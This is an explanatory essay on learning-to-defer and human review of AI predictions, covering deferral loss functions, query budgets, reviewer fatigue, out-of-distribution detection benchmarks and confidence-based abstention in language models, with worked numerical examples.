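Proofs can usefully assume a mentor who answers every query immediately and equally well, but real reviewers in banks and hospitals cannot do this. Models of learning to defer instead treat the reviewer as a second predictor, who also makes mistakes and whose answers have a cost. Newer versions also account for expensive training data, queues and reviewer fatigue.

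### When to defer to a reviewer who makes mistakes

A loss is a number that measures how badly a system did on one example, and training tries to make the average loss small. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a loss for the system and the reviewer as a team. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, studied a version that counts errors. If an error costs 1 and a query costs c, the loss is

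loss = (1 − d) × S + d × (R + c)

Here d is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. S is 1 if the system's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and R is defined the same way for the reviewer's answer.

The expected loss from answering is the system's probability of error. The expected loss from deferring is the reviewer's probability of error plus c. The system should therefore defer when

P(reviewer is right) − c > P(system is right)

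Suppose a query costs a twentieth as much as an error, and a program is right about some kind of mole 70% of the time. If the dermatologist is right 85% of the time, the program should defer, because subtracting 5 percentage points for the query still leaves 80%. If the dermatologist is right only 72% of the time, the program should answer, because the same subtraction leaves 67%. If the reviewer is never wrong, the rule becomes Chow's.

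Adding a reviewer can make a system less accurate if the operator overestimates how often the reviewer is right. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a classifier of environmental data sent 44% of its cases to a simulated reviewer. The classifier would have got 93% of those cases right on its own, so review could raise accuracy only if the reviewer did better than that. Overall accuracy was 92.7% without review, 93.6% with a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, and 91.3% with one who was right 90% of the time.

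The researchers then gave the rule the reviewer's true accuracy. With a reviewer who was right 70% of the time, this cut the average cost from 1.99 to 1.56 and the query rate from 44% to 37%. Accuracy was still 84%, far below the accuracy without review. The rule kept querying a poor reviewer because it was minimizing a cost that included a penalty for missed cases, rather than minimizing the number of errors.

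### Training on a substitute loss

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each of which should reduce the loss slightly. The team loss gives almost no guidance for this because a small adjustment usually changes neither the system's answer nor the choice of who answers, so the number of errors stays the same. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it with unlimited data and a flexible enough model produces the optimal rule.

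Madras and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no decision to defer with a probability. Their surrogate loss averages the system's loss and the reviewer's loss, weighted by that probability, with an optional penalty for deferring. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a version of this surrogate for more than two classes is not consistent. When they used it to train a system on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the system learned never to defer. Its loss on the training photographs fell to zero while the reviewer's loss stayed the same, so deferring always looked worse.

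Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives a probability to each label and to deferring, and the surrogate is

−log P(correct label) − R′ × log P(defer)

where R′ is 1 if the reviewer was right about that example and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the network for predicting the correct label, and the second rewards it for deferring when the reviewer was right. Suppose three diagnoses have true probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the reviewer is right 80% of the time. With enough data, the outputs for the three diagnoses settle at 39%, 11% and 6%, and the output for deferring settles at 44%. Deferring has the highest output, so the system defers, as it should when queries cost nothing.

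To account for a query cost after training, an operator needs the actual probability that the reviewer is right. If the network's output for deferring is 44%, dividing it by the remaining 56% gives the correct figure of 80%. But a real network can output 60% for deferring, and the same division then gives an impossible 150%. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) avoids this by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and another for whether the reviewer will be right. Each classifier gives a valid probability, and the surrogate loss is still consistent.

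Consistency guarantees little for models that are too simple to represent the optimal rule. A different guarantee applies to simple models when some rule they can represent makes no errors. The surrogate of Madras and colleagues has this guarantee but lacks consistency. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) develops surrogates that have both.

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier concentrate on cases the reviewer gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 problems with two groups of cases, one of which suited the reviewer, and limited the system to linear rules. Joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. The best version gave no weight during training to predicting the label when the reviewer was right. A system trained this way may do badly on the reviewer's cases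 if the reviewer is unavailable.

A system can also become more accurate by asking more often. In a test with simulated human labellers, joint training raised the team's accuracy on photographs from 95.1% to 96.3%, but the query rate rose from about 21% to 48%, or about 23 extra queries for each error avoided. The experiment did not penalise queries, so an operator would prefer the more accurate system only if avoiding an error was worth more than about 23 queries.

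### Inputs unlike the training data

All these methods learn from past cases where both the right answer and the reviewer's answer are known. Their guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source. On an unfamiliar input, the system has no evidence about its own accuracy or the reviewer's, so the optimal rule can only compare guesses about the two.

Suppose a program trained on X-rays of adults receives an X-ray of a child. At one hospital, only the radiologist reads children's X-rays well, and at another, only the program does. If the two hospitals have identical records for adults, any rule learned from those records for when to consult the radiologist will make the same choice at both hospitals and be wrong at one of them, no matter how many adult X-rays the records include.

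An operator can add a novelty score and send every unfamiliar input to the reviewer, regardless of the learned rule's output. This assumes that the reviewer does better than the program on unfamiliar inputs. That assumption is often reasonable, but the operator cannot confirm it from the training data.

### When training labels are expensive

Learning to defer takes up the reviewer's time before deployment, because training requires the reviewer's answers on examples. With several experts, the standard method queries all of them on every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that starts with many candidate rules for choosing an expert. For each example, it picks one expert at random and queries that expert with a probability that depends on how widely the remaining rules differ in their loss for that choice. The result of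 a query that had a one-in-ten chance counts ten times as much as one that was certain, which keeps the estimates unbiased. The algorithm then eliminates rules that do clearly worse than the best one.

If some candidate rule has no loss, the number of queries grows no faster than the square root of the number of training examples, and a sharper analysis lowers this bound to the logarithm of that number. The proof assumes that at least one expert is right about every example.

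The researchers tested the algorithm on ten public datasets. They simulated one expert for each class, who was always right about that class and guessed on the others. The algorithm was about as accurate as the standard method but used roughly 35–40% as many queries on datasets with two classes and under 30% as many on those with more.

Much of this reduction in queries comes from asking at most one expert per example. That alone halves the queries when there are two experts and cuts them to 4% when there are 26. With two experts, deciding when to ask lowered queries from 50% to 35–40% of the original number, a further reduction of only 20–30%. An organization with one reviewer should expect a reduction closer to this smaller one.

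### Answers that supply missing information

A system that defers to a human discards whatever it had worked out. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely illnesses. A blood test narrows them down to two, the patient's history also narrows them down to two, and only one illness is on both lists. A program that sees only the test is right half the time, and so is a doctor who hears only the history. If the program uses the test to choose which of them answers, the team is still right only half the time. If the program instead asks the doctor for the history and combines it with the test, it is always right.

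*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) uses an abstract version of this example to motivate a method with two predictors, one that works alone and one that also receives the reviewer's input. Under a query budget, the best rule is to rank cases by how much the reviewer's input should reduce the expected loss and ask about the highest-ranked ones.

The researchers tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each with readings from at least three physicians. When the second predictor received only a simulated physician's verdict of healthy or unhealthy, it did no better than ordinary deferral. When it received the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, its accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferral, at a query rate of 90%.

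Those shares pool the opinions of several physicians, so some of the gain may come from consulting more people. The combined system beat both the program and the simulated physician only when it asked about at least 95% of the X-rays. In this test, richer answers improved accuracy but saved hardly any of the physicians' time.

### Queues and slow replies

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a language model can return its answer or send the question to a queue for human experts. The experts are always right but slow. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a query, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. One question arrives every round, and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing one in a given round. The queue holds up to eight questions.

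If waiting cost nothing, the system should defer whenever the model's chance of being right was below 75%. With waiting costs, the threshold depends on the backlog. The calculation is simplest in the last round, when no more questions will arrive:

| Questions already waiting | Expected wait, in rounds | Cost of asking | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 69% |
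| 4 | 13.3 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.91 | 9% |

Earlier in the run the thresholds are lower still, because each query also delays later ones. The same answer from the model can therefore go to an expert in the morning and straight to the user in the afternoon. (Operating records of robotaxis include a real backlog.)

The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. It learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the question, and only after an expert has dealt with it. If the system relies on simple averages and the model's first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, it can stop deferring questions at that level and never receive the labels that would correct its estimate.

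Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by using a pessimistic estimate, roughly the lowest accuracy compatible with the labels so far, so the system keeps asking until it has enough evidence to stop. Regret is the extra cost compared with a system that knows every accuracy from the start. After T rounds, it grows like log T if the accuracies are clearly separated from the thresholds and roughly like the square root of T in the worst case, and no algorithm can do much better.

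In the experiments, a model attempted each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the same answer. On medical exam questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 attempts agreed. A system that treated such scores as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning algorithm after 100,000 rounds. On two sets of mathematics questions, where the scores were more informative, this approach generally worked about as well as the basic learning algorithm.

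### Reviewers who tire

A reviewer's accuracy can change with the time of day or with the number of queries already answered. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, model changes with time of day. The optimal rule stays the same, except that the reviewer's probability of being correct depends on the time. Their system learns the usual pattern during training and also tracks whether the reviewer's latest answers were correct.

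Mou and colleagues simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed the records of three real image labellers. Accounting for time raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a deferral rule that ignored it. Replaying the labellers' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing the reviewer's usual pattern, since withholding the record of recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. That record matters more when a reviewer has an unusual day, but a system that rarely defers cannot detect that a tired reviewer has recovered. They suggest querying the reviewer occasionally to check.

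*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* models a reviewer whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve as answering queries tires them. After the warm-up, each query makes later answers less reliable, so the system has to plan its queries over a whole session. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning, with penalties that keep the number of queries close to a target.

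In one test, simulated reviewers sorted images into 100 categories. Their accuracy started at 70–90% and could eventually fall to 40–50%, while the program alone got 65% right. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the method was right 74.0% of the time, against 71.0% for the best alternative. Its lead grew to 5 points with reviewers who tired rapidly, when every method had trained on that pattern, but was less than 1 point with reviewers who hardly tired. The benefit therefore depends on how quickly real reviewers tire, which controlled experiments can measure. The model assumes that every query is equally tiring and that reviewers do not recover during a session.

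A simpler approach is to limit each reviewer's workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes an earlier method, DeCCaF, that assigns cases within such limits but treats each reviewer's error rate as constant. Because a model of this kind leaves out any effect of workload on errors, it can't be used to choose the limits.

### The best number of queries

In an invented example, a program ranks a day's cases by risk. The q-th case has an error probability of 0.2 × e^(−q/100), which is about 20% for the riskiest case and 7% for the hundredth. A reviewer who receives Q cases catches a fraction 0.9 − 0.002Q of the errors in them.

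| Cases sent | Errors among them | Share caught | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.8 | 80% | 6.3 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 70% | 8.8 |
| 141 | 15.0 | 62% | 9.3 |
| 200 | 17.2 | 50% | 8.6 |
| 300 | 18.9 | 30% | 5.7 |

The reviewer catches the most errors when sent about 141 cases. The next case has a 4.8% chance of being an error, and the reviewer would catch about 62% of such errors, so sending it adds 0.03 to the expected number caught. But the extra work lowers the share caught by 0.2 percentage points, which reduces the expected number caught among the 15 errors already sent by 0.03.

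The best number of queries is therefore 141 even when queries are free, and the shadow price of a budget beyond that is zero. If each query costs 1% as much as an error, the best number falls to about 123. An operator who ignored fatigue and sent every case with an error probability above 2% would send 230 cases and catch 7.9 errors, fewer than by sending 100.

The peak exists because extra cases make the reviewer less accurate on all the others, including the riskiest. This could happen if the reviewer has a fixed number of hours and spends less time on each case as the number of cases grows. If the reviewer reads the riskiest cases first and tires along the way, extra cases don't reduce accuracy on the earlier ones. For example, if a catch rate of 0.9 − 0.002q applies only to the q-th case, the reviewer catches about 12 errors in 141 cases and 14 in 300.

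The reviewer can read the riskiest cases first only if the cases can wait. If they arrive in random order and need immediate answers, some of the riskiest will reach a tired reviewer. If the catch rate starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.004 with each answer, its average over Q cases is about 0.9 − 0.002Q, which gives the same peak as in the table.

### When a better machine reduces effort

Reviewers may also make less effort because they are rarely needed. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, models this effect. A principal, such as an employer, gives the final decision to either a person or an AI system. The person has to make an effort to learn which choice is best. A more reliable AI makes that effort less likely to matter, so the person has less reason to make it. A principal who wants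 the effort may therefore give the person more authority or choose a less reliable AI.

A simplified version lets us test what this argument depends on. Suppose a reviewer checks every answer and earns a bonus of 1 for each error caught. Catching a share e of the errors takes effort that costs the reviewer e²/8 per case. The reviewer does best by catching a share equal to four times the machine's error rate, up to a maximum of 100%.

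| Machine's accuracy | Share of errors caught | Team's accuracy | Bonuses per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 16 |
| 90% | 40% | 94% | 4 |
| 95% | 20% | 96% | 1 |

Replacing the 80% machine with the 90% machine makes the team less accurate but saves the employer 12 in bonuses per 100 cases. The employer therefore prefers the 80% machine only if an error costs more than six times the bonus. It has no reason to prefer the 80% machine to the 95% one, which gives the same team accuracy for less money.

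The argument also holds only if the bonus stays fixed. If the employer doubles the bonus when it installs the 90% machine, the reviewer again catches 80% of the errors and the team's accuracy rises to 98%. The employer still pays 16 per 100 cases, because the reviewer catches half as many errors. If the reviewer's effort did not depend on the bonus, for example because of professional habits, a better machine would always improve the team's accuracy.

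Finally, the reviewer in the example checks every case. Suppose instead that the 95% machine defers a quarter of its cases, including all those it gets wrong. The reviewer then sees an error rate of 20%, as with the 80% machine, and again catches 80% of the errors. The team's accuracy is 99%, and the reviewer checks a quarter as many cases, but this works only if the machine can identify the cases it gets wrong.

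## Benchmark tests of whether systems notice unfamiliar inputs

Many systems use a novelty score to catch errors on inputs unlike the training data. Researchers test these scores by training a classifier on one collection of images, showing it images from another, and checking how well the score separates the two.

### How novelty scores work

Most of an image classifier's network turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

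The simplest novelty score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the most likely class. A low value counts as a sign of novelty. The energy score uses the logits directly:

energy = −log Σ exp(zₖ)

where zₖ is the logit for class k. Suppose one image produces logits of 5, 1 and 0, and another produces 10, 6 and 5. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both images get a maximum probability of 98%. Their energies are −5 and −10. Familiar images tend to produce larger logits and so lower energies, which makes the first image look more novel.

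Other scores measure distances between features. The Mahalanobis score compares an image with the average features of each class and takes the distance to the nearest average:

score = min over classes c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

In this formula, f is the image's features, μ_c is their average for class c, and Σ describes how much the features usually vary. If one feature usually varies by 1 and another by 10, a deviation of 5 is large for the first and small for the second. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new image to one of the closest training images, such as the tenth closest, so it doesn't require averages.

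An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting points. If two networks both give a picture a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog, their predictions agree that the picture is ambiguous. If one gives cat a 100% chance and the other gives dog a 100% chance, the average prediction is still 50–50, but the separate predictions disagree. Entropy measures how spread out probabilities are, and is 0 for a 100% prediction and 1 bit for a 50–50 one. The usual score for disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, which is 0 for the first pair of networks and 1 bit for the second.

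Generative models learn how likely each possible image is, rather than which class it belongs to. An operator can treat images with a low likelihood as novel.

### AUROC and the false-positive rate

The most common measure of how well a novelty score works is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

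The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, measures a detector's errors at a single threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, sets the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of novel inputs, then reports the share of familiar inputs it also flags. The original *OpenOOD* (2022) and Li and colleagues instead treat familiar inputs as the positive class. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of novel inputs that also pass. An FPR95 of 60% can therefore mean that the system asks a human about 60% of familiar inputs or that it misses 60% of novel ones.

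### Results on near and far images

Benchmarks call novel images near-OOD if they resemble the training data and far-OOD if they don't. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, other small photographs of objects are near-OOD, while handwritten digits and textures are far-OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* compared about 40 methods. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for four of the scores above and for ASH, which discards the weaker activations inside the network before computing a score.

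| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No method was best on every dataset. ASH was the best of these five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The gap between the near and far test sets on ImageNet exists partly by definition, because the benchmark's makers sorted those sets by how difficult they were for detectors. Every method did much worse in another version of the test, which counted blurred or restyled pictures of familiar objects as familiar.

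More recent methods use vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) is about how to choose "negative" texts, which describe things outside the known classes and give the model alternatives to match an image to. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the paper's method separated handwritten digits from familiar images perfectly. With ImageNet as the familiar data, its AUROC on textures was 96.7% and its FPR95 was 18%. On NINCO, a near-OOD collection that researchers checked by hand, the AUROC was 84.2% and the FPR95 was 61%.

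Far-OOD detection is therefore close to solved on some of these tests, but near-OOD detection is not. An FPR95 of 61% is poor under either definition. The difference matters because many of the inputs that most need human review are near-OOD. For example, a scan of a rare disease from the usual scanner looks much more like the training data than a photograph of gravel does. Vision-language models also have an advantage over newly trained classifiers, since they may have seen the "novel" kinds of object during training.

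### Generative models and house numbers

Likelihood once seemed like the principled way to detect unfamiliar inputs, because a generative model learns what its training data look like. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of things like dogs, trucks and horses, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

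The model assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 pictures. They took 2.39 bits per dimension to encode, against 3.46 for the CIFAR-10 pictures, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits, which makes a typical house number more likely under the model by a factor with nearly a thousand digits. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would have referred the familiar CIFAR-10 pictures to a human and let the house numbers through.

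Two other kinds of generative model did the same, and so did Glow when trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. But the effect ran in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result partly by pixel averages and variances. House numbers have a similar average to CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less, so they sit near the middle of the distribution the model learned. An input near the middle can still be unfamiliar. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin.

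### The case that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that such failures are not specific to generative models. A classifier can also be confident about unfamiliar images, as their striped textures showed. Distances between features have a similar weakness, because they measure whether the features are unusual, not whether the input came from a different source.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them similar features. The Mahalanobis score distinguished dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing.

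To test how much of the detection problem lies in a model's features, researchers trained an "oracle" on both familiar and novel images, although a real detector never sees the novel ones in advance. Where the oracle fails, the features do not contain the information in a form that a simple detector can use. For the largest model they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard near-OOD set.

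Real detectors did worse than the oracle, often because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one kind of novel image made the score worse at detecting others, so choosing them required knowing in advance which kind would appear.

Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, a threshold on logit-based scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average. An operator using such a threshold would have sent 5% of familiar images to a person and still missed most of the novel ones.

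The usual remedies have costs or limits:

- Ensembles and related methods measure uncertainty about which model is right. That uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though novel inputs still exist. In a test with three classes, more familiar data made this kind of score worse at detecting novelty.
- Training a network to be unsure about a set of sample outliers improved detection on most benchmarks. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images.
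- Adding an "anything else" class works when the examples resemble what arrives later. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognized bottles and cans as novel but not hamsters and mice.

Larger models help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes this claim in its title, and Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes is useful. But they found that increasing model size closed the gap on hard near-OOD images very slowly.

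Balachandran (2026) responds in *Decodable but Not Detectable* that some poor results come from faulty tests. On a set of scanned documents, one detector had an AUROC of 33%, which is worse than guessing. The supposedly novel class was office memos, but memos were in both the model's training data and the data that defined "familiar", so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91%.

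This kind of mistake doesn't seem to explain the results on standard benchmarks. Balachandran's test for it flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of familiar and novel data, and that pair was hard for a different reason. The corrected experiments also support Li and colleagues' main point. A classifier given labelled novel examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such examples did as well.

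### What can be learned from familiar data alone

Fang and colleagues showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm can learn from familiar data alone to detect every possible kind of novel data. They extended this result in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

One obstacle is that familiar and new sources can produce the same inputs. Suppose a certain blurry image could come from either. The best decision depends on how often the new source produces such images, and the training data contain nothing about that, so two situations with identical training data can have opposite best decisions.

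Removing the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee that a system can learn to tell them apart, because any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples. An input that falls in a gap might be a familiar kind that hasn't come up yet or something new. For a common type of neural network, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They concluded that nobody should expect a universal detector and that different settings need different detectors.

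Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, studied a weaker requirement that lets the amount of training data needed depend on the familiar source, instead of setting one limit for all sources. Detection was still impossible when the only assumption was that familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It became possible with a further assumption, such as a minimum distance between familiar and novel inputs.

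If novel inputs are known to always be more than some distance from familiar ones, say 1 unit, the system can simply accept everything within that distance of a training example and ask about the rest. It never misses a novel input, and its needless queries become rarer as the training data fill in the familiar region. Like the similar distance check in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, this method can need an enormous number of examples when inputs have many dimensions.

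The theory fits the benchmark results fairly well. Handwritten digits are far from photographs of animals, so detectors find the gap between them. Near-OOD inputs are hard to detect because the gap between them and the training data is small or missing.

### Rare novelty and the number of queries

Benchmarks often contain thousands of novel images, but in deployment novel inputs may be rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs are novel. A detector that catches 95% of them and flags 20% of familiar inputs produces

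- 950 correct flags (95% of 1,000)
- 199,800 false alarms (20% of 999,000)

The detector would send a reviewer 200,750 queries in total, of which 0.47% would concern something novel. At 30 seconds each, the queries would take about 1,700 hours. If the false-positive rate were 60%, which is closer to the near-OOD results, the detector would flag about 600,000 inputs, and only 0.16% of them would be novel.

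The detector in this example is better than it looks. Its AUROC is 96% if the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves of equal width. The false alarms are due almost entirely to the large number of familiar inputs.

An operator who cannot make 200,750 queries can rank the inputs by score and send a human only the highest-scoring ones. The table is calculated from the same assumed bell curves.

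| Inputs sent to the reviewer | Novel inputs among them | Share that are novel | Novel inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 246 | 25% | 754 |
| 10,000 | 555 | 5.6% | 445 |
| 50,000 | 798 | 1.6% | 202 |
| 200,750 | 950 | 0.47% | 50 |

Ranking makes a small query budget far more useful, since a random sample of 1,000 inputs would contain only about one novel input. The top 10,000 ranked inputs contain more than half of the novel ones, for a twentieth of the work. The last novel inputs are no easier to find with ranking than by random sampling. Increasing the number found from 798 to 950 takes another 150,750 queries, or about 1,000 for each additional novel input.

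The figures for short lists depend heavily on the most extreme scores. If a few thousand familiar images are badly blurred and score higher than almost everything else, they could fill the top of the list. The AUROC would hardly change, because these images make up less than 1% of the familiar inputs. An operator with a small budget should therefore measure how many of the top-ranked inputs are novel.

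### Why language models use confidence instead

It is hard to define what is unfamiliar to a language model, because its training text may cover much of the public internet and developers usually can't check whether a question resembles something in it. Familiarity would also be a poor guide to accuracy. A model may correctly compute a sum that never appeared in its training text, yet give the wrong birth date for a minor historical figure whom the text covers at length.

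Novelty detection is possible for models with a narrow task. But when Li and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, a threshold that let through 95% of familiar sentence pairs also let through more than 90% of pairs from two other collections. One of those collections is for the same task, so some of these misses may have been harmless.

For general models, researchers mostly estimate whether the answer is right. They use several kinds of signal:

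- Token probabilities show how strongly the model favoured each word or part of a word that it wrote. Averaging their negative logarithms gives a simple uncertainty score.
- Agreement among samples shows whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. Ten answers that all mean the same thing score 0, and an even split between two meanings scores 1 bit.
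- Stated confidence is the figure a model gives when someone asks how sure it is.
- Internal probes are small classifiers that read the model's activations and predict whether its answer will be correct. Training one requires questions with known answers.

### Confidently wrong answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers vary in meaning, so it can miss an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* tested four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on general-knowledge and medical questions. On the general-knowledge questions, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 75% to 88%, and a probe scored 75% to 89%. Semantic entropy was better for two of the models, the probe was better for one, and they tied on the fourth.

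For one model, many answers had a semantic entropy of exactly zero, and some of those were wrong. This limits how far an entropy threshold can lower the error rate. If 12% of the zero-entropy answers are wrong, for example, the strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all of these, and the error rate is 12%. With another model and a set of biomedical questions, entropy scores could not bring the error rate below 15% unless the model answered hardly any questions.

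The probe gave different scores to answers with the same entropy. Combining the probe with entropy generally improved both the ranking and the match between target and actual error rates. The main exception was on the hardest medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably help. Larger models may behave differently.

### What training to abstain adds

Training a model to abstain looks like a way around these weak signals. Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind OpenOOD) compared this with an outside threshold at the same coverage, across three models and three sets of factual questions. They divided the benefit into two parts, giving more correct answers and choosing better which answers to withhold:

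risk = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate, c is coverage, A is the net gain in correct answers as a share of the questions answered, and D is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong.

D averaged 84.3% with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method. A threshold on semantic entropy reached 84.6% without training, while a threshold on token probabilities reached only 59.5%. The trained models still made fewer errors overall because their answers had improved, with A averaging 5.1%.

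For example, suppose the original model is wrong 40% of the time and the system answers 75% of questions. With these average values, the error rate among its answers is 33.5% with token probabilities, 25.1% with semantic entropy and 20.2% with abstention training. Abstention training has a lower error rate than semantic entropy entirely because it produces better answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a threshold based on a probe. When both methods answered the same share of questions, theirs had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's.

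Training may help more when the model has to decide before it attempts an answer. Yang and colleagues trained models to either solve a question or delegate it, and scored those decisions with macro F1, which weights both choices equally. On mathematics questions, training raised one model's score from 0.51 to 0.80. Checking for agreement among five sampled answers scored nearly as well, at 0.78, but required the model to write out five solutions first.

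Reinforcement learning left that model's ability to solve problems intact, but supervised training on only "solve" or "delegate" labels cut it to 13% of its original level.

### Unanswerable questions and penalties for errors

Some questions have no answer a model could know, because they contain a false premise or ask about the future. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* to test models on such questions, and report in its subtitle that reasoning models fail on them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that large evaluations of this kind show that neither bigger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixes the problem.

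Nguyen and colleagues looked for the cause inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared the highest logit among words that would begin an answer with the highest among words that would begin an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 81%, but the answer logit was still higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

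The study found that a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components, largely controlled whether the model answered or abstained. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, but too weakly. A small classifier that read these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did, and it also worked on benchmarks it had not been trained on. The models therefore contained information about when to abstain that they did not fully use.

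A similar gap appears when errors become more expensive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. A model that is right with probability p should answer only if

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The break-even confidence is 50% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 100. The models kept answering almost every question even when λ was 100, the highest value tested. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

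The models scored better when an outside rule applied the formula to their stated confidence than when they made their own decisions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the outside rule raised GPT-5 mini's average score under penalties of 10 or more from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. These scores are scaled for the size of the penalty.

Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which is better than even the outside rule did. The models' stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence averaged 89% on questions it often got wrong. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but the result agrees with the mixed effect of risk instructions that Lei and colleagues found in 2026.

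### Thresholds with a guarantee

An operator can correct for overconfidence by checking a model's scores against known answers. Conformal prediction does this with a calibration set, which contains labelled examples that the model didn't train on. In its usual form, it produces a set of possible labels instead of a single answer.

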